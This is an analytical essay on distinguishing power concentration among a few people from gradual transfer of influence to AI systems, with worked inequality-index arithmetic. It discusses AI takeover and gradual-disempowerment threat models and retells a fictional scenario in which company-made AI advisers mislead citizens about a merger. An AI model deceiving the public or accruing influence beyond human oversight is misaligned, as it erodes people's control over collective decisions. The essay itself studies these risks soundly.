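# Telling concentration of power among humans apart from transfer of influence to AI systems

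## How does power concentrating among a few people differ from power passing to AI systems?

AI could reduce an ordinary person's say over society in two ways. A small group might gain power by commanding AI systems that do the work other people used to do, which writers on AI risk call power concentration. Or companies, governments and media might gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that people as a whole, including the rich and well-connected, lose their say. These writers call this second process gradual disempowerment.

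Someone who has lost influence may find it hard to tell whether it went to a few people or to AI systems, since her vote, labour and opinion count for less either way. An indicator (a statistic updated regularly to follow a trend) has the same problem if it tracks only what ordinary people have lost. Telling the two apart requires asking who or what holds the influence now, which requires a fairly exact idea of what influence is.

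### Influence as a difference made

The political scientist Robert Dahl supplied a usable definition. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, wrote Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic left at a junction where it usually goes straight on does have power. Dahl put the difference as a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability of an outcome if the actor does something, and p₂ its probability if the actor does not. The amount of power is then

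M = p₁ − p₂.

If the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, the president's power over that decision is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities were equal, the president would have no power over the decision, even if the Senate often did what the president wanted.

Influence here means a causal effect of this kind on collective outcomes, such as which laws pass, what gets built and what a society comes to believe. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, mainly to keep the task manageable, but the subtraction does not require that limit, and M does not depend on what the actor intends. So one can ask whether a ministry's decisions would differ if an AI system's output differed, without first settling whether the system wants anything. Other definitions are stricter. *A Broad Definition of Agential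 Power*, a philosophical essay, ties power to how far an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs, and it is far from clear that any AI system does anything voluntarily.

Influence, defined causally, is distinct from money, office and skill, although they usually accompany it. These belong to what Dahl called the base of power, the resources an actor could exploit. They have no effect on anyone until someone uses them, and they may stop working. A citizen living on a generous state payment, funded by industries that no longer need her, could have a high income and no effect on any decision.

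People can also be well off without having influence. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. Someone with a luck of 0.9 and a decisiveness of zero has a 90% chance of getting what they want but no influence over whether they get it. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful. The contented subjects of a kind dictator are lucky in Barry's sense, as people would be if AI systems looked after them well.

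Keith Dowding, a political scientist who built on Barry's work, called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments protect their interests without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that governments do this because their electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their business. This seems right, and it means that a tally of visible interventions would miss the influence people hold without acting. The better test is whether the outcome would change if those people wanted something else.

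Dahl also saw a limit to comparing power that no later refinement has removed. He could get ten students to come in for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought one could not say who had more power without first treating the two sets of responses as comparable. Because there is no general stock of power to divide up, an *influence share*, the fraction of all influence over a given system or set of decisions that one holder has, is meaningful only once the system or decisions are specified.

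### Growing abilities and shrinking shares

Philosophers commonly separate power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that someone can gain power-to without anyone losing, whereas illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. So AI systems could become enormously capable without people becoming any less able to lead good lives. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, resists the sharp division and treats the two as aspects of a single concept of social power, because what a person has the power to do also depends on social relations.

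Influence over a collective decision fits Pansardi's view fairly well. It is a power to bring something about, but everyone has to live with the same result, so more weight for one participant means less for the rest. A person's share of influence can therefore fall even as their abilities grow. Suppose a hundred residents and one property developer send submissions to a planning office, which weighs them purely by volume. Each resident can write one page a week and the developer can write a hundred, so each resident has half a per cent of the influence. If AI then lets each resident write ten pages a week and the developer ten thousand, each resident becomes ten times as productive, but their share drops to about 0.09 per cent, less than a fifth of what it was.

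The residents have gained absolute power, since each can do more than before, but have lost relative power. People can also lose absolute power without losing relative power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without AI gaining it. If AI-generated spam left the planning office unable to decide anything, everyone's control over building in the town would fall, but their shares of the remaining influence might not change. Because influence shares are relative, they are useful for identifying who gained what others lost, but poor at detecting a loss from which nobody gained.

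### A few people in command

People who worry about concentration start from the fact that rulers and magnates have traditionally needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Even the smallest coups have depended on other people's restraint. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but a force that small can succeed only if larger ones do not step in. An army of obedient machines would not depend on such restraint in the same way. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because healthy, content people work, pay taxes and rarely rebel. That reason weakens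 once AI companies supply most government revenue.

Hadshar illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 it builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, but the council's economic models forecast collapse if the proposal goes ahead, and it is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger, usually weaker models made by one of the two companies, are told that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives' systems draft most of the council's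 proposals and evaluate the options, and every major decision fits the executives' vision.

In this story, AI systems do nearly all the work of government, but people hold the influence. If the Apex executives had wanted a different future, their systems would have steered towards that one. This is *concentration among humans*, in which a few people gain influence at the expense of other people. The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to whether this has happened.

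The scenario is deliberately stylised, and Hadshar lists forces that could work against it. For example, competition could put equally good AI in many hands, and the explosive acceleration of AI research on which Apex's lead depends might never happen or might soon die down. The least convincing step is probably the one from controlling one institution to controlling everything, since no single body today makes all the important decisions. Hadshar concedes that a group that seized one government in a coup could still be far from total control.

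### Nobody in command

Gradual disempowerment can happen without an Apex and without any AI system plotting or seizing anything. Kulveit and colleagues first set out the thesis in January 2025, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably only because they could not run without human participation. As machines become the more competitive option for labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, that dependence disappears, and so does the pressure to serve people.

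A hypothetical insurance company shows how power might pass to AI systems. The company lets an AI system set its premiums because the system is faster and better at it than the actuaries, and its rivals do the same. When a director insists on checking prices by hand, the company loses customers and the shareholders replace her with someone who leaves pricing to the system. The regulator cannot read filings as fast as firms now produce them, so it buys AI systems to review them and later to draft the rules. Voters learn about all this from AI-generated news and AI companions, and the versions that hold attention best are the ones that spread. The board still meets, the minister still signs the rules and elections still take place. But a minister who wanted a different rule could not get it drafted or enforced without the systems, and a country that tried to do without them would fall behind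 its neighbours.

Applied to the minister, Dahl's subtraction now gives something close to zero. The British tax authority offers a milder precedent: it collects revenue in His Majesty's name, and His Majesty has next to no say in how much or for what. There, of course, the influence went to other people. In the insurance story it goes to systems that do not exercise it on any human's behalf, and that is what *transfer to AI systems* means. (Whether such systems could really escape the people at the top of firms and states is a matter of dispute.)

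Transfer to AI systems can also be sudden. Much of the older literature concerns AI takeover, in which misaligned systems, whose goals are not the ones their makers or users wanted, actively seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) separates the two dangers by whether the AI is misaligned. Misaligned AI might deprive all humans of control over their future, while AI that faithfully pursues human goals might give whoever commands it unparalleled power over everybody else. Gradual transfer does not fit this division, because each system in the insurance example may be doing just what its buyer asked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and that in one of them AI systems come to orchestrate society without people ever challenging them. People often do challenge changes that take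 away their livelihoods, so an account of gradual transfer has to explain why those challenges fail.

Both theses are forecasts that rest far more on argument and historical analogy than on measurement. They also overlap. Hadshar finds no clear line between human and AI power concentration and expects many scenarios to involve both. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a loss of influence is concentration and how much is transfer than to ask which one it is.

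### What hangs on the difference

In the Apex story, somebody can still change course. The executives could relent, fall out with one another or lose a court case, and the urgent question is whom they answer to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might unfold, holds that concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment; one would also have to explain why the available ways of correcting it fail. Hadshar gives reasons to think they might. Strikes and uprisings have less force when machines do the work and the fighting, and a government of AI systems could preserve a dictator's values long after the dictator's death. The ability to reverse course may therefore survive only among the few. Still, the remedies are wider access to the best AI, contracts that stop any one body from gaining too much influence, and outside scrutiny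 of what the systems are trained to do, all of which move influence from some people to others or hold those who have it to account.

None of that restores the influence people lose in the insurance story. Suppose that humans together retain a tenth of the influence over economic policy there. A democratic reform could divide that tenth equally among them, but the AI systems would still hold the other nine tenths. Bales uses the word disenfranchisement for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and notes that it would rule out both decisions made on a dictator's whim and decisions made by democratic consultation. Recovering the influence would mean taking decisions back from the systems or making the systems accountable to people, probably with some loss of competitiveness. Mistaking a concentration of power among humans for a transfer to AI systems is just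 as unhelpful. A law requiring a human to approve every important decision would do something for the insurance company's customers, but the Apex executives could comply with it without giving up any power.

Transferring power to AI systems is not necessarily worse than concentrating it among a few people, or even bad. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to treating every handover of decisions as a defeat. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might handle hard problems so much better that refusing to hand over decisions would be a grave mistake. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is undesirable, but remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. An indicator of influence could record the same transfer in a dictatorship and a democracy.

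## Why can median influence not tell the two apart?

*Median influence* is the influence share of the person in the middle of a ranking of all humans by influence. Like median income, it tracks how a typical person is faring. But it falls whether ordinary people lose influence to an elite or to AI systems.

### What the median is made of

Let N be the number of humans, and let H be the *human share*, the sum of all humans' influence shares. H is 1 if AI systems hold no influence of their own and 0.7 if they hold 30%. The average person's share is then H/N. If r is the ratio of the median share to the average share among humans, it follows that

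median influence = (H / N) × r.

This is true by definition and requires no assumptions about AI or politics. H falls when influence passes to AI systems. r falls when influence passes from people in the middle to people at the top, because the median drops while the average stays the same. A falling median could therefore come from either change.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that a change in the median between two dates splits exactly into three parts:

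Δ ln(median) = Δ ln H + Δ ln r − Δ ln N.

Multiplying the median by N corrects for population growth, which shrinks everyone's share of influence. If a town of 100 equally influential people grows to 110, each person's share falls from 1% to about 0.91%, although no elite or AI system has gained anything. The product compares the median person's share with the share each person would have if people split all influence equally. In the examples below, N stays at 100.

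### Three societies with the same median

Suppose 100 people each start with 1% of all influence over their society's decisions. The table shows three things that could happen to them. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems together | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Each of the ten strongest people | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
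| Each of the other ninety people | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Median influence** | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **H** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **r** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| **Top tenth of humans' share of all influence** | 10% | 55% | 5% | 35% |

Case A is pure concentration. Humans still hold all the influence, so the average share is 1%, but the middle person has half of that. Case B is pure transfer. The average has dropped to 0.5%, and the middle person has exactly the average share. Case C mixes the two. The average is 0.8% and the middle person has 0.5%, so r is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625.

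Someone who knew only the median would see 0.5% each time. Nor are these the only possibilities. With 100 people and a median of 0.5%, AI systems could hold anything from none of the influence to 74.5% of it. (At the upper extreme, 51 people hold 0.5% each and the other 49 hold nothing.)

The logarithms also show how much each process contributed to the fall in median influence in Case C. The median halves, so its logarithm falls by 0.693, of which 0.223 comes from H and 0.470 from r. Transfer therefore accounts for about 32% of the fall and inequality among people for about 68%.

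If the loss is measured in percentage points, the share attributed to transfer depends on which fall is applied first. If the fall in H comes first, the median drops from 1% to 0.8%, so transfer accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 points lost, or 40%. If the fall in r comes first, the median drops to 0.625%, which leaves 0.125 points, or 25%, for transfer. Nolan, Roser and Thewissen, in *GDP per Capita Versus Median Household Income*, met a similar problem when they split the gap between economic growth and typical incomes in 27 rich countries into five factors, and they acknowledged that the order of their steps was to some degree arbitrary. The order makes no difference when one uses logarithms and the formula only multiplies its terms.

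### The same split in pay statistics

Economists already split medians this way to find out why typical pay has lagged behind output. Labour's share of income takes the place of H, and the ratio of median to average pay takes the place of r. Schwellnus, Kappeler and Pionnier (2017), in *Decoupling of Wages from Productivity*, studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s. Labour's share fell in about two thirds of them, and the ratio of median to average wages fell in nearly all. The two did not always move together. In Sweden, labour's share rose by 3.6 percentage points while the median wage fell relative to the average. In Spain, labour's share fell by 2.8 points, but the median wage did not fall relative to the average.

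In American data, the mix changes over time. *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, covers 1979 to 2019. Output per hour, after subtracting depreciation, grew by 59.7%, average hourly compensation by 48.4% and median compensation by 16.3%. Average compensation ended at 93% of what it would have been had it kept pace with output (1.484 / 1.597), and the ratio of median to average compensation fell to 78% of its 1979 level (1.163 / 1.484). Measured in logarithms, about a quarter of the median's lag behind output came from labour's falling share and about three quarters from growing inequality among workers.

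The proportions were quite different within shorter periods. EPI estimates that inequality among workers accounted for 66% of the gap from 1979 to 1995, and labour's falling share for 13%. From 2000 to 2019, the figures were 44.5% and 47.5%. Differences between price indices account for the rest. The median worker fell behind in both periods, so median pay alone would not have shown that the reasons had changed.

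The arithmetic is similar, but a fall in labour's share is not equivalent to a fall in H. Income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are also people, so a fall in labour's share may itself be a form of concentration. The pay studies do show that results can depend heavily on what is counted. When Schwellnus and colleagues left out housing, farming, mining and the public sector, the average fall in labour's share shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. H would probably be just as sensitive to which decisions were included. A country that let AI systems place all its advertisements but kept them out of its courts could have a high or low H, depending on how much weight advertising gets.

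### Do the strongest people lose too?

The simplest test is the last row of the table, which shows the top tenth of humans' share of all influence, human and AI. That share starts at 10% and becomes 55% in Case A, 5% in Case B and 35% in Case C. It must rise if a few people have taken what others lost. If AI systems have taken influence from everyone, it falls, because even the most powerful humans have less than before, like the minister and the company director in the insurance story.

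One can also investigate this question without first working out every citizen's influence. The most powerful people are relatively few, and one can ask, as Dahl would, whether decisions would be different if they acted differently.

If the most influential tenth of humans hold only 5% of all influence, AI systems must hold at least half. The top tenth always hold at least a tenth of human influence, because their average share is at least as large as everyone else's, so humans together can hold at most 50% of the total. Inequality among humans cannot explain the 5% figure, since it never pushes the top tenth's share of human influence below 10%.

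A rise in the top tenth's share is a sign of concentration but does not rule out transfer. In Case C the share more than triples even though a fifth of all influence has gone to AI systems. An unchanged share does not rule out transfer either. Suppose AI systems take 45%, the ten strongest people keep 1% each and the other ninety drop to 0.5% each. The top tenth still has 10%, and no human has gained, because everything the ninety lost went to AI systems.

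That example also shows a weakness in r, which can fall even when nobody has taken influence from anyone else. Here it falls to 0.91 because the ten who kept their influence are now above the average, and in logarithms about 14% of the median's fall counts as inequality among people. A fall in r means only that the median has dropped relative to the average human. The top tenth's share helps to show whether an elite gained.

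The test is harder to apply to real societies because they do not start out equal. If the top tenth began with 55% of all influence, a democratic reform could lower that share without involving any AI system. The median would normally rise in that case, so a falling top share points to transfer only when the median is also falling. Even then, the influence might have gone to people between the median and the top tenth, and one would need H to be sure.

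The top tenth may also be too wide a group. Schwellnus and colleagues found that wages at the 90th percentile grew about as fast as the median wage, while the wages of the top 1% grew several times as fast. Influence could follow the same pattern. If one of the hundred people rises to 5% and the other ninety-nine fall to 0.5%, the top tenth's share is 9.5%, slightly lower than at the start, even though one person has become five times as influential. It would be sensible to calculate the shares of the top hundredth and of still smaller groups too.

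### Losses that leave the median and the average unchanged

Because r depends only on the median and the average, influence can shift greatly among other people without changing it. In the earlier example of 100 people with 1% each, suppose that 49 of them lose all their influence to one person, who now has 50%, while the other fifty keep 1% each. The person in the middle of the ranking is one of those fifty, so the median is still 1%. The average is also still 1%, since no influence has left the human population. H and r therefore both remain at 1, even though the top tenth's share has risen from 10% to 59%.

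The ratio can even improve when the weakest become worse off. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example in which the highest income in the poorest tenth of a population is $100 and the lowest income in the richest tenth is $2,000. The difference is 95% of the larger income. If the poorest person then gives money to the best-off member of the poorest tenth, raising that member's income to $120, the difference falls to 94% of the larger income, as if incomes had become more equal.

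The same thing can happen to r. Suppose that in Case A the forty weakest people lose all their influence to the fifty just above them. Median influence rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, and r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which looks almost like equality. But forty people now have no influence, and the ten strongest still have 55%.

### Why one number is not enough

Separating concentration from transfer takes at least two numbers, one for how much influence humans have in total and another for how they divide it. When the population is constant, H and r together account exactly for the median, and no smaller set does. The top tenth's share of all influence covers much of what r misses. Several familiar statistics can't separate the two processes alone, because each is unaffected by one of them.

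Average influence per person changes only when influence transfers to AI systems. In Case A it stays at 1%, because ten people gain what the other ninety lose. The OECD likewise cautions that its figures on labour's share and average labour income do not take account of inequality among workers.

Measures of inequality among humans can detect concentration of power but can miss a transfer of influence to AI systems. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It rises from 0 to 0.45 in Case A but stays at 0 in Case B, where the top tenth of people still hold 10% of *human* influence. This is because economists design such measures to stay the same when everybody's income doubles or halves, which is usually reasonable for incomes. For influence, it means that AI systems could take 99% of the total without changing the Gini coefficient,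 provided they took the same proportion from everyone.

One might hope to combine the level of human influence and its distribution in a single index. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do something like this for a different purpose, to give AI systems a goal that protects people's power. They measure a person's power, I, by the range of goals that person could attain, so that someone able to attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. They then combine everyone's power as

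P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all humans and a larger ξ puts more weight on the weak. Powerful people count for very little in this sum, and adding an all-powerful person would not change P at all.

If each person's influence share is proportional to the number of goals they can attain, and ξ is 1, Case A lowers P by 0.86 bits. P would fall by exactly the same amount if AI systems instead took 45% of all influence and left every person with 0.55%. This may be a good feature for an AI system meant to protect the powerless, since people with little power need help regardless of who gained from their loss. But an indicator of where influence has gone needs to give more weight to the people who gained it.

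## How does a Theil index separate inequality within and between groups?

The Theil index, which the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil proposed in the 1960s to measure income inequality, gives more weight to those who have gained. It also splits exactly into a part due to differences between group averages and a part due to differences within groups. If humans are one group and AI systems the other, the between-group part should reflect transfer, and the within-group part concentration. Nobody seems to have published such an index for people and AI systems together, so the influence figures below all come from invented societies.

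### Inequality as surprise

Suppose there are n holders of influence. Holder i has influence share sᵢ and population share pᵢ, which is 1/n if each holder counts once. The *Theil index* is

T = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all holders. A holder whose influence matches its population share adds nothing, because ln 1 is 0. Holders with more than that add a positive amount, and holders with less subtract something, though never enough to make the total negative. T is 0 when influence is perfectly equal and reaches its maximum, ln n, when one holder has all of it. A holder with no influence adds 0, since s ln s shrinks to nothing as s does.

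The formula comes from information theory, where the surprise of an event with probability q is ln(1/q), so rarer events are more surprising. If every unit of influence were a raffle ticket with its holder's name on it, someone who assumed that influence was equal would expect to draw name i with probability pᵢ, and drawing it would surprise her by ln(1/pᵢ). If she knew the real shares, the same draw would surprise her by ln(1/sᵢ). The difference is ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), and T is its average over many draws, which is how much knowing the real shares would reduce her surprise on average.

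The economist Amartya Sen called the Theil index, T, an arbitrary formula without much intuitive sense. Its values are easier to interpret by comparison with a society where a fraction f of the population shares all the influence equally and everyone else has none. In that society, T equals ln(1/f). A T of 0.63 therefore means as much inequality as in a society where about 53% of people share all the influence equally and the other 47% have none.

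### Splitting the index

Let H be the human share, as before, and let w be the humans' *population weight*, the fraction of the counted population that is human. For any person i,

sᵢ / pᵢ = (H / w) × (sᵢ / H) / (pᵢ / w).

The factor H/w compares the average human with the average holder of any kind. The rest compares this person with the average human. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Multiplying by sᵢ and adding up over all humans, whose shares sum to H, then gives

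H ln(H / w) + H × T_hum,

where T_hum is the Theil index for humans alone. The same steps for AI systems, with 1 − H and 1 − w in place of H and w, complete the index:

T = [H ln(H/w) + (1 − H) ln((1 − H)/(1 − w))] + [H × T_hum + (1 − H) × T_AI].

T is exactly the sum of the two bracketed terms. The first, the *between-group term*, is the value T would have if every human had the average human's influence and every AI system had the average AI system's. The second, the *within-group term*, is the average inequality inside each group, weighted by the group's share of influence.

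### The three societies again

Applying this to Cases A, B and C requires deciding how many members of the population the AI systems count as. The simplest choice is to count them all as one member, though the results depend heavily on this choice. There are then 101 holders, w is 100/101, and T_AI is 0 because a group of one cannot be unequal.

In Case A, where humans hold everything, the between-group term is ln(101/100), or about 0.01. Ten people hold 55% of human influence at 5.5 times the average each, and ninety hold 45% at half the average each, so

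T_hum = 0.55 ln 5.5 + 0.45 ln 0.5 = 0.938 − 0.312 = 0.626.

Since H is 1, that is also the within-group term.

In Case B humans and AI systems hold half each. The average human has 0.505 times the average holder's influence, and the single AI member has 50.5 times as much. The between-group term is

0.5 ln 0.505 + 0.5 ln 50.5 = −0.342 + 1.961 = 1.619,

and the within-group term is 0, because all the people are equal.

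Case C needs both calculations. The between-group term is 0.8 ln 0.808 + 0.2 ln 20.2, or about 0.43. Among humans, the top ten hold 43.75% of human influence, each with 4.375 times the human average, and the other ninety hold 56.25%, each with 0.625 times the average. T_hum is therefore 0.4375 ln 4.375 + 0.5625 ln 0.625, or about 0.38. Multiplying it by H = 0.8 gives a within-group term of about 0.31.

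| | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Between-group term** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.43 |
| **Within-group term** | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.31 |
| **T** | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| **T_hum** | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.38 |

The within-group and between-group terms distinguish societies that median influence could not. Their total, T, is much less useful, since Cases A and C have similar values of T for different reasons.

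In Case C the between-group term makes up 59% of T, but transfer accounted for only about 32% of the fall in median influence. The figures differ because T measures inequality among all 101 holders and gives heavy weight to the one with a fifth of all influence.

The starting column shows 0.01, even though people are perfectly equal there, because the population includes an AI member with no influence and T includes this gap as inequality. If AI systems then gained influence, the between-group term would fall until they held 1/101 of the total, and then rise. The term measures how far apart the group averages are but doesn't show which is higher, so one needs H to know the direction.

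### A trap in the weights

Suppose that people stay as unequal as in Case A, with the top tenth holding 55% of human influence, but AI systems take half of all influence. H is now 0.5, so the within-group term is 0.5 × 0.626, or 0.31. The term has halved, so an official who used it to measure concentration would report a large improvement, even though people divide their remaining influence just as they did before.

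She would also get almost the same reading as in Case C, where the top tenth hold only 44% of human influence. The distortion gets worse as H falls. If one of the 100 people held all human influence, T_hum would be ln 100, or 4.6, the maximum for 100 people. But if humans held only 1% of all influence, this dictatorship would contribute 0.046 to T, less than a sixth of what the much milder inequality in Case C contributes.

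The formula correctly gives little weight to how people divide 1% of influence, because T measures inequality in all of it. But anyone who wants to know whether an elite is gaining influence relative to other people should look at T_hum itself and publish it next to H.

Theil's other index avoids the trap. The *mean log deviation*, L, swaps the roles of the two shares:

L = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ).

L splits in the same way, except that its within-group term uses each group's population weight. With Case A's distribution among humans, the within-group term of L is 0.45 whether H is 1 or 0.5.

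However, L becomes infinite if any holder has zero influence, because pᵢ/sᵢ then divides by zero. That rules out using L for Case A and even for the starting point, where the AI member has no influence. The same problem arises with people, many of whom plausibly have no influence over a given decision. Replacing the zero with a tiny number does not help much, because the choice of number is arbitrary and the between-group term grows as that number shrinks. If the AI member in Case A had a millionth of all influence, the term would be 0.08, and if it had a billionth, 0.15.

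L works better for humans alone, provided that each has at least some influence. It is then the logarithm of average influence minus the average of everyone's logarithms, which leads to a close relative of the earlier formula for the median:

Δ ln(geometric mean) = Δ ln H − Δ L_hum − Δ ln N.

The geometric mean is another measure of a typical person's influence. It falls to 0.64% in Case A, 0.5% in Case B and 0.61% in Case C. Transfer to AI systems accounts for none of the fall in Case A, all of it in Case B and 45% in Case C. Unlike the ratio of the median to the average, L_hum rises whenever influence moves from a weaker person to a stronger one, wherever they rank.

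### Which indices split cleanly

T and L belong to a family called generalised entropy indices, which have one adjustable parameter, α:

GE(α) = Σ pᵢ [(sᵢ / pᵢ)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1)).

The formula is undefined at α = 0 and α = 1, but it approaches L as α nears 0 and T as α nears 1. At α = 2 it equals half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Raising α makes the index more sensitive to very large shares, and lowering it makes the index more sensitive to very small ones.

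All these indices split into a between-group term and a weighted sum of the inequality inside groups. The weight on a group is its population share to the power 1 − α, times its influence share to the power α. The higher α is, the more a fall in H, the human share of influence, reduces the weight on inequality among humans. Halving H halves that weight when α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when α is 2. When α is ½, the weight falls by only 29%, and the index stays finite even if some holders have no influence. That may be a reasonable compromise, although the weights do not add up to 1, so the within-group term is not a true average.

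Under fairly weak conditions on an index's form, *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) derives every index that equals a weighted sum of inequality within groups plus a contribution from differences between group means. Of these, the indices that stay the same when everybody's income doubles form a family with a single parameter, which includes both of Theil's formulas and the squared coefficient of variation.

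Requiring particular weights narrows the choice to one index. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) summarises results by the economist François Bourguignon (1979) and Shorrocks (1980) as showing that, under the standard conditions, L is the only index that splits exactly with population weights, and T is the only one that does so with income shares as weights. So no index combines T's tolerance of zeros with L's stable weights and still splits exactly.

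Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, proved that if overall inequality can be calculated from each group's size, average and internal inequality by any formula, not only a sum, then the index is a rescaled version of one that splits additively. The rescaling may change the index's values but never which of two societies is more unequal. So any indicator that can be calculated from H, w and the inequality inside each group must rank societies the same way as some additively decomposable index.

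### What the Gini coefficient leaves over

The Gini coefficient is not in this family. It is based on the gaps between every pair of holders. The gaps between pairs within a group give a within-group part, and the gap between group averages gives a between-group part, but the two add up to the whole only if the groups do not overlap.

If two people and one AI system hold 60%, 30% and 10% of all influence, in some order, the Gini coefficient is 0.33 and the Theil index T is 0.20, whichever of the three is the AI system. But how T divides into inequality within groups and inequality between humans and AI depends heavily on which share the AI system holds.

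| | AI system has 30%, people have 60% and 10% | AI system has 60%, people have 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Gini: between groups** | 10% | 80% |
| **Gini: within groups** | 50% | 20% |
| **Gini: left over** | 40% | 0% |
| **T: between groups** | 1% | 74% |
| **T: within groups** | 99% | 26% |

When the AI system has a larger share than both people, the Gini coefficient splits fully into inequality within groups and inequality between them. When its share falls between theirs, 40% of the coefficient belongs to neither part. The AI system is 30 points below one person and 20 points above the other, so the differences across the two groups add up to 50 points. But the average person has 35%, only 5 points more than the AI system, because the gaps run in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which produces the leftover 40%.

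Economists have known about this *overlap term* since the 1970s and have argued over what it means. Komarova recounts that Mookherjee and Shorrocks found in 1982 that it is hard to interpret economically, while Lambert and Decoster held in 2005 that it reflects the Gini coefficient's sensitivity to overlap and isn't a defect of the formula. Overlap between humans and AI systems is likely to be normal when the quantity measured is influence. For example, AI systems that screen job applications or set insurance premiums could easily have more influence than most citizens but less than a minister.

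In 2026, Heikkuri and Schief published a new way to split the Gini coefficient into within-group and between-group parts with no remainder. For three people, two of them in the same group, Komarova calculates the within-group part as one-third of the gap between those two, and the between-group part as one-third of the sum of their gaps with the other person. This split would be poorly suited to telling concentration among people apart from transfer to AI systems, because an indicator built on it could register a transfer when only inequality among people had grown. Suppose two people have 1/2 and 1/6 of all influence and an AI system has 1/3. The average person then has as much influence as the AI system, yet half of the Gini coefficient counts as inequality between the groups.

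### What a clean split does not guarantee

Komarova tested four indices (T, L, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation) on every possible division of income among three people, two of whom form a group. To pass, the between-group part must never be negative, must be zero exactly when the group averages are equal, must grow as the averages move apart, and must not change when income is redistributed within the group. T passes all the tests with income shares as weights, and L passes them all with population weights. Each fails with the other's weights, and the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation fail some tests with either. The failures would remain with more people, because larger populations contain many comparisons of the same kind.

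Most errors occur in calculating the between-group part. In one of Komarova's examples, two people in a group have incomes of $0 and $46,500, and a third person outside it has $43,500. The outsider earns 87% more than the group's average. If a researcher calculates T for all three people and subtracts the group's inequality weighted by its population share, she gets −0.06 for between-group inequality. Weighting by income share, which is the correct method, gives +0.05.

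The negative number shows what would happen to inequality if the group averages became equal while everyone kept the same share of their own group's income. The two people in the group would then have $0 and $60,000, and the outsider would have $30,000. T would rise from 0.41 to 0.46 because the richest person would become even richer.

The same thing can happen with influence. Suppose that one dictator holds half of all influence, the single AI member holds the other half and 99 people have none. T is 3.92. If the AI member's share fell to 1/101 and the rest of its half went to people in proportion to what they already had, the dictator would get all of it and T would rise to 4.56. So even with the right weights, the between-group term of T doesn't measure how much inequality would fall if people took their influence back, because that depends on which people got it.

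L is better in this respect because its within-group weights do not depend on how much influence each group has. If the group averages became equal, the remaining inequality would equal L's within-group term exactly. In Case C, T's within-group term is 0.31, but equalizing the group averages would leave T at 0.38.

Some researchers avoid the restrictions on indices by using a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It removes each source of inequality in every possible order and averages the effects. The parts add up to the total for any index, and even for the median. In the earlier calculation for Case C, transfer accounted for 40% or 25% of the median's fall, depending on the order, so this method would put its share at 32.5%. But Komarova points out that such parts are average marginal effects, which are not the same as the inequality between or within groups.

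### Incomes within and between countries

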